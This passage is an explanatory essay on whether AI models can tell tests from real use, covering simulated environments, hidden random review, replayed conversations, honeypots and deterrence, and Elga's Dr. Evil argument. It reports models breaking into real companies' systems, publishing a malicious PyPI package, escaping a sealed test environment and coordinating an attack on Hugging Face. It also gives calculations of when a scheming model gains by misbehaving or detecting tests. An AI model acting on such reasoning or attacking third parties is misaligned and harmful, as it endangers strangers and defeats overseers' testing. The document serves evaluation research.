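Now suppose the model runs the dam for a month. It raises a gate by a few centimetres, watches the level downstream, answers a farmer's complaint and adjusts the gate again. It sees the response to each action before choosing the next. A fixed script won't work, because even three options at each of ten points allow 59,049 different sequences of events. The tester needs a simulation that can respond to whatever the model does.

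Small errors matter much more in a long test. Suppose a model takes 20 actions a day for 30 days, and each simulated response to an action has an independent 0.5% chance of containing an error that never occurs in real use. A test with one response has a 99.5% chance of being free of these errors, but a test with 600 has only about a 5% chance. If tests and deployment were equally common, a month without such errors would make deployment about 20 times as likely as a test.

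The model can gather this evidence while doing its job honestly, since raising a gate by a few centimetres is part of the work. By the time it has a chance to do serious harm, it may have seen hundreds of responses to harmless actions. In a long project, the safe-to-dangerous shift helps the model distinguish a test from real use mostly through ordinary actions that do no damage, although the shift is often described as a difference in what the model could do to the world.

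A few month-long tests without errors would still catch a model that misbehaved after every error-free month, but tests that long are expensive. A tester who could afford only ten would have a 40% chance of completing at least one without an error.

### Letting small things really happen

Testers could avoid much of this simulation by letting some actions take effect. If the dam's gates really move by a few centimetres, the river responds and nobody has to compute its response. Or a tester could give a model $50 and a small shop to run, with real suppliers and customers. For harmless actions, this removes the difference between test and deployment. A tester may also be willing to risk some minor harm, such as a loss of up to $50 in each of 1,000 tests, or $50,000 at most.

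The method stops working long before catastrophe. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) separates low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and average performance matters, from high-stakes settings, where the worst failures matter most. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing the alignment problem this way. When stakes are low, people can absorb a mistake, learn from it and correct the model. They can't do this with an action that might kill thousands of people.

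Real stakes are hard to justify in a test even when the harm would be only financial. Suppose misbehaviour in such a test would cost $1 billion and the tester will accept a total expected loss of $100,000. The tester can run one test only if the chance that the model misbehaves is at most one in 10,000. For 1,000 such tests, the chance in each would have to be at most one in 10 million, and a tester who already knew the model was that reliable would have little need to test it.

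Small stakes make an episode more believable but don't make misbehaviour more attractive, so testers can't infer much about large temptations from small ones. A scheming model that expects better opportunities later has no reason to steal $50 and risk retraining. Its honesty in the shop, even with real money and real customers, would be weak evidence of what it would do with control of a bank.

Real consequences from ordinary work are more useful as a lead-up to a larger temptation. The tester lets the model's ordinary work for the month take effect, then offers one dangerous opportunity and blocks any harmful action before it takes effect. Everything the model has seen before its decision is real except the opportunity, and the first false consequence comes after the tester has learned what the model chose.

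This works best when the harm depends on one decisive action, like opening the floodgates. Other harms build up over many steps, each depending on the real result of the last. If a model needs 40 steps to gain control of a company's accounts, the tester might let the first 20 happen and simulate the rest. At the same 0.5% chance of an error per simulated response, all 20 simulated responses would be free of errors about 90% of the time, compared with 5% for a fully simulated month. So the length of the simulated stretch matters more than the length of the project. But the tester has to know when to switch from real responses to simulated ones, and a model cleverer than the tester may pass that point while every step still looks harmless.

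## Tests cut from real use, and real use made to look like a test

A tester who lets a model's ordinary work take effect and blocks only one dangerous action still has to invent the opportunity for that action, unless the tester takes the opportunity from deployment too.

Suppose a bank uses a model to carry out customers' instructions. A customer asks to move $4,000, and the model reads the request, looks at the account and issues a command. A random draw that the model can't see then decides whether the command takes effect. In 99 cases out of 100 the bank's computer carries it out, and in the other it holds the command back for a reviewer to study. The held command is a test, because it would have no effect even if it were harmful, while the other 99 cases are deployment.

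Let P(o) be the probability that a real request produces observation o. The draw doesn't depend on o, so the held-back commands and the commands that go through are both random samples of all commands. Therefore T(o) = P(o) = D(o) for every possible o, which is perfect indistinguishability. The bank doesn't need to know what might give a test away, because an episode becomes a test only after the model has made its observations. The model's odds of being in a test stay at 1:99, however capable it is.

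The held-back commands also give the bank a fair estimate of what the model does the rest of the time. If the model misdirects one payment in 500, reviewers should find about 20 misdirected payments among 10,000 held-back commands.

The bank may want to hold back risky commands more often. If it holds back half of all payments above $1 million and 1% of the rest, a $2 million payment has a 50% chance of being a test. Tests and deployment are then no longer perfectly indistinguishable, because large payments make up a larger share of tests than of deployment. But as long as the bank holds back at least 1% of every kind of payment, the model never has grounds to be more than 99% sure that a payment is real.

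### Where the hidden draw stops working

The guarantee covers one decision and ends at the model's next observation. A command produces a receipt only if it goes through, so when the computer holds one back, the tester has to end the episode, forge a receipt or make the model wait. Ending the episode is the cleanest choice, but it would interrupt many long jobs. With a 1% chance of a test at each of 100 commands, the bank would break off 63% of its jobs before they were finished.

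If reviewers work quickly and release the harmless commands, most jobs can continue. A delay may then reveal that the last command was a test, but it gives no information about the next one, because each command is selected independently at random. Customers would have to put up with the delays, and reviewers would see only fragments of a harm that builds up over many commands. They might also release something harmful without recognising it. Vojta imagines a 100-page business strategy that increases the AI's influence through what look like coincidences. Holding it back for study achieves little if nobody can find what is wrong with it.

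A draw can also select only requests that somebody has made. If nobody has put the model in charge of a power grid, no held-back command will show what it would do with one. New kinds of model bring new kinds of situation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed, during limited use inside the company, in ways that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model, then used those failures to build new tests.

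The most serious limit is that 99 commands in 100 take effect. The bank suffers about 99 misdirected payments for each one it holds back, which it may be able to afford. But if a model would issue a catastrophic command at its first opportunity, the draw has a 99% chance of letting it through. Holding back half the commands would still leave a 50% chance of catastrophe, and if all of them are held back, the model is no longer deployed. So the hidden draw is a good way to study a model that is already in use and can do only limited damage, but it can't establish that a new model is safe to release.

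Before releasing a new model, a company could send it a copy of each live request while the old model does the actual work. The company would not carry out any of the new model's commands. For a single decision, the new model would receive exactly the input it would have received in service that day. But if it had information that the company always does this before a release, any sign that the release had already happened would be evidence of deployment.

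### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI does something similar with recorded conversations instead of live requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the method. Researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, remove information that identifies the users, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, which no user receives, and another model grades it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

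The replayed conversations look much more like real use than ordinary tests do. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify individual conversations, it labelled 5.12% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real ones. In each of six groups of ordinary tests, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% as tests. The model's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

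Replay also preserves how often each kind of request occurs, so the researchers could use the rate of misbehaviour in the replies as a forecast and check it after release. When the frequency of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half between models, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for a set of prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them. Replay was less successful at forecasting the rates themselves, and for GPT-5.4 its forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

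The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real one, such as tools that worked differently. Using conversations with an older model would by itself have caused a smaller error, at most about 2.5-fold. A replay can evidently change how a model behaves without looking like a test, so concealing the test, though necessary when a model adapts to tests, isn't enough for a good forecast.

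Replay also misses rare events. The study gives the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a replay of one million would probably not contain. It proposes replaying more of the conversations in which trouble is likely and correcting the estimate afterwards. The correction works for a model that behaves the same in tests and deployment, but the changed mix of conversations again gives the model a clue that it is being tested. If risky conversations are 100 times as common in the replay as in real use, seeing one raises the odds that the model is in a test 100-fold.

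Outside testers can't see a company's records, but they can use a rougher version of this method with public conversations. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with each of three models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data.

### Work that continues after the first reply

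A replayed chat needs only one reply, so it stays close to the single-decision case, where the hidden draw works. But an agent's task may involve hundreds of commands, and each needs a response from files or services that may have changed since the original session. Restoring them all to their old state is often impractical, and connecting an unreleased model to the live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to predict.

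OpenAI's researchers therefore had another model invent the responses. To help keep these close to the facts, they gave it the record of the original session, a working copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulation in 11.6% of pairs when the simulating model had none of these aids, and in 49.5%, about the rate of guessing, when it had them all.

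This is the best measured result for agents, but the setting favoured the simulation because the sample contained only sessions for which the researchers had the complete code. The original record also becomes less useful when the new model acts differently from the old one. If the new model attempts a kind of sabotage that the old one never tried, the simulating model has to invent the response from much less evidence. An inconsistent response is a greater danger earlier on, while the model is still doing honest work, because after a sabotage attempt the tester has at least seen the attempt. OpenAI plans to keep improving its simulations and checking whether their results still predict behaviour in live use.

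Timing can reveal a test even when every document is genuine. Vojta considers a researcher who asks several models for advice on a real grant proposal, to see whether any of them would sabotage it. The researcher probably finished the proposal just before the deadline, so the tests have to take place after the deadline. The models may then notice that it has passed, or find a message confirming that the proposal was submitted. Removing such traces is manageable for one proposal, but for a large project it may amount to building a staged environment after all.

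### Testing models on one's own work

Vojta recommends testing models on work that the tester really does, and the grant proposal is one example. An AI company can use its own research, and an academic can use real grant proposals, which the company would have to make up. Each organisation can easily build such tests only from its own work, so good coverage would need many organisations to take part.

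The UK AI Security Institute did this with its own coding work. When Souly and colleagues showed models one transcript at a time, the models judged staged coding tasks to be tests about as often as they did real sessions. Igor Ivanov, who developed the LURE alignment tests, reports making tests for scheming that were indistinguishable from production data.

Replay tests what a model would do next in a situation that really arose. Anthropic's tests that begin with real internal transcripts go further, because the tester can add a situation that didn't arise, such as a chance to disable a monitor. The tester then has to make the transition from the real transcript to the invented temptation convincing. Real material may not help much with this, judging by how little it helped with the shutdown scenario that Kissane and colleagues tested. Business Standard reports that Anthropic will also maintain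 arguments for safety that don't depend on realistic tests, including monitoring of models in use.

Some of the most important tests can't be built because nobody has the necessary records. Vojta notes that the method can't test how a model would act on opportunities to seize power in places where no skilled tester has inside access. For example, an army might let a model plan operations but not let anyone build tests from those plans.

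### Giving the model less to see

The alternative is to leave the tests as they are and make deployment resemble them. A company can do this by withholding information from the model, but only if it withholds the same information in both settings. Vojta points out that cutting off the internet only during tests makes them easier to distinguish from deployment, since a model that has information about this practice can use internet access as proof that it is deployed.

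Withholding the same information from a system in tests and deployment can't increase the total variation distance (TV) between them, by the data processing inequality, and may reduce it. The imaginary coding assistant's tests and real jobs had a TV of 0.38. Suppose the company now sends it every piece of code with only the instruction "improve this", so that it can't tell repairs from security reviews. Repairs and reviews together make up 90% of tests and 80% of real jobs. Puzzles still occur only in tests and archives only in deployment, so TV falls to 0.20. If the company also stops accepting archive jobs, TV falls to 0.10 and no real job is recognisable as real.

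In this example, both measures make the assistant less useful. It will probably do a poor security review if it doesn't know the customer wants one, and the company gives up a fifth of its business by refusing archives. Vojta makes the same objection to withholding information in general. A model can't prepare a tax return without knowing the client's income, or run a company without knowing about the company.

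Vojta also considers a softer rule, under which the model gets only what its task requires and the company sometimes refuses its requests for more. The company would have to refuse all similar requests too, or the model could find a refused paper on another website. Vojta expects the rule to erode in practice, because staff under time pressure would give a deployed model whatever it asked for. The model would notice this pattern, and getting what it asked for would then be a sign of deployment.

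### Making real inputs worse

A company can also lower the quality of the deployed model's inputs until testers can imitate them. For example, if testers can only produce blurry fake video, the company can blur the real camera footage to match.

Suppose the simulated water levels given to the model that runs a dam are on average 1 centimetre too high, and that readings normally vary by about 1 centimetre around their average. If tests and deployment are equally common, the model can tell them apart from one reading 69% of the time. If the company adds random errors in both settings, so that readings vary by 10 centimetres, the model's accuracy on one reading drops to 52%, barely better than guessing. But independent errors average out, so after 100 readings the model is right 69% of the time again. The added errors only delay detection, and they make each reading less accurate. Blurring works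 better when it permanently removes a detail, as when a camera never records the texture that would have revealed a fake.

A more drastic proposal is to add deliberate flaws to deployment. Tests contain mistakes and inconsistencies, so if real use contained similar ones, a mistake would no longer be evidence of a test. Vojta thinks this is a bad idea, because a company can copy only the flaws it knows about. For example, it might occasionally give the deployed model out-of-date figures because its tests contain some. The model could then no longer use out-of-date figures to recognize a test, but it could still notice other differences that nobody had thought to copy.

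The company also can't safely falsify important information, because false readings could make a self-driving car crash and false figures could get a taxpayer into trouble. It would have to limit the flaws it adds to unimportant details. A model that inferred this could ignore those details and focus on the parts the company has to keep accurate.

Vojta's verdict is a little harsh when the company has identified a tell, because copying it into deployment does weaken it. But removing it takes a lot of copying. In an earlier example, a model found something odd in 99% of tests and 20% of real episodes, so finding nothing odd raised the odds of deployment 80-fold. If the company planted oddities until 90% of real episodes contained one, finding nothing odd would still raise the odds tenfold, and it would still happen in 100,000 of every million real episodes. To remove the model's advantage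 entirely, the company would have to keep spoiling real work until 99% of episodes contained an oddity.

Planting signs of a test throughout real use is also dangerous, because a model that mistakes its surroundings for a simulation may do things it would otherwise avoid. This happened in the security exercises that accidentally had internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

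### What happened with virtual machines

Computer security researchers have already had a version of this argument about virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run as programs on real ones. Researchers run malicious software on virtual machines to study it safely, and they worried that the software would detect the simulation and behave harmlessly. Some hoped to build a virtual machine that no program could distinguish from a physical one.

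In *Compatibility is Not Transparency*, Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues (2007) judged it infeasible to build a virtual machine that software cannot distinguish from real hardware. Builders of virtual machines take many shortcuts to make ordinary programs run correctly and fast, and software can find those shortcuts if it looks for them. Removing them all would mean simulating the hardware in full detail, and simulators that reproduced every processor cycle ran about 25,000 times slower than a real machine. That slowness would make the virtual machine easier to recognise, because software with a network connection can compare the machine's speed with outside events.

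Garfinkel and colleagues nevertheless thought that the worry was mostly unwarranted. Businesses were moving their real servers onto virtual machines, so malicious software that avoided virtual machines would soon pass up a large share of its commercial and military targets. If every test machine is virtual and so are 5% of real servers, a machine is 20 times as likely to be virtual in a test as in real use. If 80% of real servers are virtual, it is only 1.25 times as likely. Recognising a virtual machine then gives the software little evidence that it is being tested, even though the simulation has not improved.

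This is an encouraging precedent for changing deployment. Unlike blurred cameras, virtual servers were useful to businesses, which adopted them for that reason, and the loss of the tell was a by-product. AI testers could look for similar changes. For example, if companies routinely ran their agents inside isolated copies of their systems as a precaution, working inside a copy would no longer suggest a test.

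The precedent applies less well to a patient scheming model. When 80% of servers are virtual, the other 20% are still recognisable as real. Someone who writes malicious software usually wants many victims, and would lose most of them if the software acted only on physical machines. A scheming model might need only one good opportunity and could pass up the rest.

### Asking the model to cooperate

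Jasmine Li and Alex Turner propose no longer relying on concealment as the main defence. They would let the model recognise tests and train it to cooperate by helping testers form accurate beliefs about how it behaves in deployment. A cooperative model that tends to cut corners would also do so in a test, even if it knew it was being tested.

*Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* tests two ways of making a model cooperate with testing. One is an instruction at the start of each conversation, and the other is further training on invented documents that describe the model as cooperative. The experiments measured the gap between a model's behaviour when it recognised a test and when it did not. In five of seven settings, the documents closed between 70% and 100% of the gap. In the other two, they did no better than comparison documents. With GPT-4.1-mini, a gap of 5% fell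 to zero, while documents that encouraged the model to resist testing widened it to 20%.

The method doesn't obviously require a model with good aims. A person who lies to almost everyone may still tell a doctor the truth, and a model might likewise have a habit of answering testers honestly even if it deceives others. It is less clear whether that habit would survive in a model with strong unwanted goals, because an honest answer might lead to retraining.

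Vojta supports the related idea of asking the model not to investigate whether it is in a test, and to report that it is in one if it becomes sure by accident. Testers could then treat a violation as a sign of misalignment. But on a task that requires close study of the real world, even a well-meaning model couldn't help finding out, which would raise a false alarm. A company eager to release its model might then learn to ignore the alarms. Developers also can't yet rely on models to follow instructions of any kind.

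A scheming model that behaves well unless it is sure it is deployed further complicates the measurements, because it will behave equally well in tests it recognises and tests it only half suspects. It will look as cooperative as a model whose training succeeded. Telling the two apart by their behaviour would again require a test that the scheming model was sure was real use.

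## Randomised honeypots and the model's doubt about what is real

If testers can't convince a scheming model that a test is real, they may still be able to make it doubt that real use is real. Suppose the model waits to misbehave until it is sure enough that it has been deployed. Even imperfect honeypots will then stop it from ever misbehaving, provided they are common and convincing enough to keep it from becoming that sure.

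How sure is sure enough depends on the stakes. Suppose a model comes across an opportunity to misbehave that is real with probability p. If it takes a real opportunity, it gains B. If the opportunity is a honeypot, the testers catch the model and it loses L, for instance because they retrain it. Declining costs it nothing. On average, taking the opportunity is worth p × B − (1 − p) × L, which is positive only if

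p > L/(L + B).

When the gain and the loss are the same size, acting is worthwhile for the model if it is more than 50% sure the opportunity is real. The threshold rises to 90% if the loss is nine times the gain, and falls to 10% if the gain is nine times the loss. If a failed attempt at a real opportunity brings the same loss, these thresholds apply to the probability that the opportunity is real and the attempt succeeds. A model that is 80% sure an opportunity is real, but expects only half of such attempts to succeed, has a 40% chance of gaining anything. Good monitoring in deployment therefore adds to the deterrent by making real attempts less likely to succeed.

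Suppose testers stage 99 honeypots for every real opportunity, in random order, and the model can't tell them apart. Each opportunity then has a 1% chance of being real, so acting is worthwhile only if the gain is more than 99 times the loss. With N equally convincing honeypots per real opportunity, the gain has to be more than N times the loss.

Strong evidence can undo this. If the model sees something 10,000 times as likely in real use as in a honeypot, the odds that the opportunity is real rise from 1:99 to 10,000:99, a probability of about 99%. The model should then expect to gain from acting unless the possible loss is more than about 100 times the possible gain. To bring the probability back down to 1%, the testers would need 990,000 honeypots for every real opportunity. They would do better to make the existing 99 more realistic. If the same observation were only ten times as likely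 in real use, it would raise the probability to just 9%.

Some people propose showing a model random inputs during testing so that it can never be certain it is deployed. Vojta replies that the model can act without certainty. If it quickly estimates a 99.99% probability that it is deployed, the remaining doubt deters it only if the loss from being caught misbehaving in a test is at least about 10,000 times the gain from misbehaving in deployment.

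### What deterrence requires

Only episodes that offer a real or apparent chance to cause serious harm count towards the ratio of 99 to 1. If a model does a million jobs and ten of them offer a real chance, 990 honeypots are enough, which is less than 0.1% of its work. But if every programming job gives a coding agent a chance to plant a security hole, a million jobs require 99 million honeypots. The method is practical only where real opportunities are rare.

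Rare opportunities also tend to be large. If control of a company is worth 1,000 times what the model stands to lose, testers need at least 1,000 convincing honeypots for each real chance to seize it. Vojta's conjecture about cost implies that such situations are the hardest to fake. Unconvincing honeypots contribute almost nothing. If the model recognises 95 of 99 honeypots as fake, only four are left to confuse with the one real opportunity, so an opportunity it cannot rule out has a one in five chance of being real.

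Testers also only partly control how much a model would lose if it were caught. The model has little to lose from retraining if it expects its developer to replace it next month anyway, but more if it expects a better opportunity later, because detection now would remove that opportunity too.

Honeypots deter a model only if it believes testers use them. Vojta makes a similar point about tests that rewind whenever the model notices a flaw. Developers mostly don't run such tests, and current models have that information, so Vojta doesn't expect the mere possibility of such a test to restrain them. If developers started running them, Vojta thinks models would learn of it and begin to hold back, much as they already remark that scheming is risky because people read their reasoning.

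A honeypot can also catch a model that it fails to deter. Vojta considers a model that has a small chance of misbehaving whenever it thinks it has a real opportunity. If testers run N indistinguishable tests before every real use, the odds are about N to 1 that its first offence happens in a test, however small that chance is. With 99 tests per use, the first offence has a 1% chance of happening in real use. If testers run only one test per 100 uses, the odds are about 100 to 1 that it happens in real use. Vojta adds that tests that seem independent may be correlated, in which case running many of them gives less protection than their number suggests.

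### What to believe when situations look alike

The 1% figure assumes that a model facing 100 situations it can't tell apart should consider each equally likely to be the one it is in. This is a claim about *self-locating belief*, a belief about which of several similar situations one is in now. Someone could have complete information about the world, including that it contains 99 honeypots and one real opportunity, and still not know which of the 100 they are facing.

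Elga's 2004 philosophy paper *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* defends this kind of even-handedness with a story. Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable base on the moon, ready to destroy the Earth. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never deceives anyone. The Force has built a duplicate of Dr. Evil in a replica of the base, and the duplicate has exactly the same experiences, including reading this message. The Force will torture the duplicate if he doesn't surrender within ten minutes, but it can do nothing to the real Dr. Evil. The man reading the message can't tell which of the two he is, and Elga concludes that he should consider the two possibilities equally likely and surrender.

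This verdict rests on the principle that two situations deserve equal credence if they feel exactly alike from the inside and belong to the same possible world. Without the condition about worlds, everyone would have to give even odds to being a brain in a vat whose experiences are all fed to it by a machine, which is absurd. That hypothesis describes a different world from the one people believe in, and Elga thinks it reasonable to give it very little credence. But someone already confident that the world contains such brains, with experiences just like their own, can't dismiss the possibility of being one so easily.

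Elga argues for the principle using the example of a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The toss does not affect the duplication. When Al wakes, he should give heads a probability of 10%, even if he learns that he is Al and not the duplicate.

Elga then changes the story so that only Al wakes after heads and only the duplicate wakes after tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, because somebody was going to wake in this same state either way. The probability of heads therefore stays at 10%, so "tails, and I am the duplicate" is nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al". In the original story, "tails, and I am Al" is also nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al". The two tails cases must therefore be equally likely, at 45% each, and the two heads cases share the remaining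 10%.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this is circular, because the version in which only one man wakes relies on a claim that already assumes the principle. For example, suppose Al trusts his memories a little and thinks he is 70% likely to be Al. In that version, "heads, and I am Al" has a weight of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and "tails, and I am the duplicate" has a weight of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. On waking, he should therefore raise the probability of heads from 10% to about 21%. It would stay at 10% only if he began by treating the two identities as equally likely.

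Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, argues that principles of this kind usually confuse risk with uncertainty and lead to incoherent views in some paradoxical cases, and that Elga's principle does both. Risk involves known odds, as with a fair die. Under uncertainty the odds are unknown, and a person with no reason to favour one of two possibilities may also have no reason to assign each exactly 50%.

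These objections matter less for honeypots than for Dr. Evil. If testers decide by a random draw whether the next opportunity will be real, the model faces risk in the ordinary sense. It needs no special principle to see that it would be right about 99 times out of 100 if it always guessed "honeypot".

A more serious weakness, which follows from Elga's condition about worlds, is that the model must be confident that the honeypots exist. Dr. Evil is told about his duplicate by a Force that never lies. Suppose a model instead thinks there is an 80% chance that its developer runs no honeypots and a 20% chance that it runs 99 for every real opportunity. If meeting an opportunity doesn't change those figures, the probability that it is real is about 80% (80% plus 1% of 20%). But the model could also reason that opportunities are 100 times as common if the developer runs honeypots, so meeting an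 opportunity is strong evidence that honeypots exist. The probability that the opportunity is real is then about 5%. Elga's principle doesn't settle which calculation is right, because it compares situations only within a single world, and philosophers disagree about similar cases.

Even an agent that accepts the probabilities might not act on them. *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a blog post, noted a resemblance between Dr. Evil's predicament and a proposal for deterring an AI. Its author guessed that Elga would honestly answer no if asked whether he would give in, and admitted that nobody could prove the guess wrong.

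Elga was also uneasy about the conclusion because Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats that share his experiences, each of which would be tortured if it surrendered. He would then probably be one of those brains, so he should refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains that would suffer if they refused, Dr. Evil with millions, and so on. Deterrence by duplicates therefore works only while the duplicates punished for refusing outnumber those punished for surrendering.

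### Doubting the whole world

A honeypot makes an AI doubt whether a single episode is real. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that an AI might behave well because its whole world may be a simulation. The idea is attractive because people wouldn't have to stage anything. The AI would only have to take seriously the possibility that someone outside its world is watching and will treat it according to how it behaves. If the AI had little to gain from misbehaving, the threshold would be low, and this could work even if it considered a simulation unlikely. An AI that could get nearly everything it wants by cooperating would risk a lot for a small gain if it misbehaved.

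Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would recognise the real world by its size and detail, and they think that any remaining doubt would not change its behaviour. On the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they allow that it might wonder about powerful simulators beyond the physical universe, but say it would have no particular reason to think those simulators care what it does to human beings. It would have to weigh a tiny risk of punishment against the resources that people control on its home planet, which would be very useful to it early on. It would also have to consider equally remote possibilities on the other side, such as an alien who would be upset if it *didn't* kill the humans.

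Elga's race between brains in vats has the same structure. If the AI thinks simulators who punish cruelty are as likely as simulators who punish mercy, the two threats cancel and it can do as it likes. Anyone relying on simulation to restrain an AI needs a reason to think that the simulators who punish cruelty are more common or more powerful. One possible reason is that people who build AI have an obvious motive to simulate AIs and reward the safe ones, while nobody has an obvious motive to reward an AI for killing its makers. This gives the AI some reason for restraint, but it's hard to say how likely it should consider such a simulation.

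Ordinary honeypots avoid this problem because the testers exist, they publish their methods, and the behaviour they punish is widely known. A model that suspects a single episode is a test therefore has a much better reason to behave well than one that suspects its whole universe is simulated, provided the episode really could be staged.

### Tests run years later

Testers could also stage a honeypot years after the date it simulates, since they may have ordinary reasons to run a model on old data, such as checking its predictions against what happened. If they staged 99 tests in 2032 for every real opportunity in 2028, Elga's principle would seem to imply a 1% chance that the model is facing the real one. Vojta replied that a model that seizes power in 2028 prevents the later tests.

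To put the reply in numbers, suppose the model acts on every opportunity of this kind. There is a 50% chance that a real one will arise in 2028 and an 80% chance that the attempt would succeed, so this policy succeeds 40% of the time. The rest of the time, the developer stays in charge and catches the model, either at once or in a later test. Acting is worthwhile if L/(L + B) is below 40%, which is true when the gain B is more than 1.5 times the loss L. The number of later tests doesn't affect this threshold, so 99,000 would deter the model no more than one would. If the testers had instead staged the 99 honeypots before 2028, they would have caught this model at the first one.

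Vojta notes that the reply assumes a real opportunity is likely to arise. If the chance were only 1%, the policy would succeed less than 1% of the time, and the later tests would deter the model about as well as mixing 99 honeypots in with each real opportunity. The later tests may also be a weak threat, because the developer will probably have retired the model by 2032. Being caught would then matter to the model only if it cares about its reputation or what happens to its successors.

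### Taking real events for a test

Doubt about what is real can also make a model dangerous. A scheming model has a reason to behave well if it suspects a honeypot, but a model that is only trying to complete an exercise may act harmfully because it concludes that nobody can get hurt.

A careful model would hold back in both cases. Suppose that breaking into a computer gains one point if the computer is part of an exercise and does 1,000 points of harm if it belongs to a real company. The break-in is then justified only if the company has less than about a one in 1,000 chance of being real. A model should therefore not break in even if it correctly believes that 99 out of 100 such targets are fake. The danger comes from models that treat "probably a test" as "certainly a test", and frequent honeypots could encourage that habit if harming a fake victim has no consequences for the model.

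The hacking exercises that accidentally had internet access provide the best evidence of how this happens. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because a false briefing had led Claude to believe that its targets were simulated. In a fuller assessment later, Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, so the false briefing explains only part of what happened.

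The models also differed in what they believed about their situation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target, but wrongly assumed that it was allowed to attack the company as part of the task. It obtained passwords and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. It attacked much less often when researchers replayed the episode with added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

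An unreleased research model came closer to an honest mistake about reality. When its intended target shut down, it spent a long time investigating whether the internet it had found was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It then broke into the systems of unrelated organisations, mistaking their computers for other contestants' targets, until it recognised a real company and stopped. Anthropic at first found this encouraging, but when researchers replayed the episode from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. In another replay, the instructions let the model abandon a broken task without penalty, and it did so every time after losing its target.

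In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Early on, it had written that this would be a real attack and not acceptable if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026.

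Anthropic tested how well the evidence supported that conclusion. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual command results from the incident, without the surrounding context, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described only about 1% of them as signs of the real internet. It could evidently recognise the evidence but did not do so during the task.

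Stronger evidence that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. Researchers edited the episode just before the model committed to publishing the package, so that the internet looked more real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took a harmful step stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live computer on the public internet made the model abandon its original plan every time. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

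In one exchange, the model estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead despite that risk, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2%. The model should have stopped at either figure, because the attack could have seriously harmed strangers.

Nobody has established what Mythos 5 believed. Its answers contradicted one another. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers said the operators would not see them, and in 13% otherwise. Tools that read its internal activity gave weak evidence of doubts it didn't express. Anthropic found no sign that the model was consciously deceiving anyone, and has arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

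In a simulated copy of the incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of attempts, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. This improvement is hard to interpret because the two newer models took those actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. A simulation can't easily show whether a model would say the same thing, and act on it, when its surroundings were real.

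### When agents know the target is real

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, had a different cause. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models used flaws in an internal software library to reach the internet, and eventually ran their own code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol.

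Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had set up and used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. The investigators checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the reasoning of one agent that called the attack on a third party "arguably unauthorized" and then reminded itself of its goal. A few agents refused to take part.

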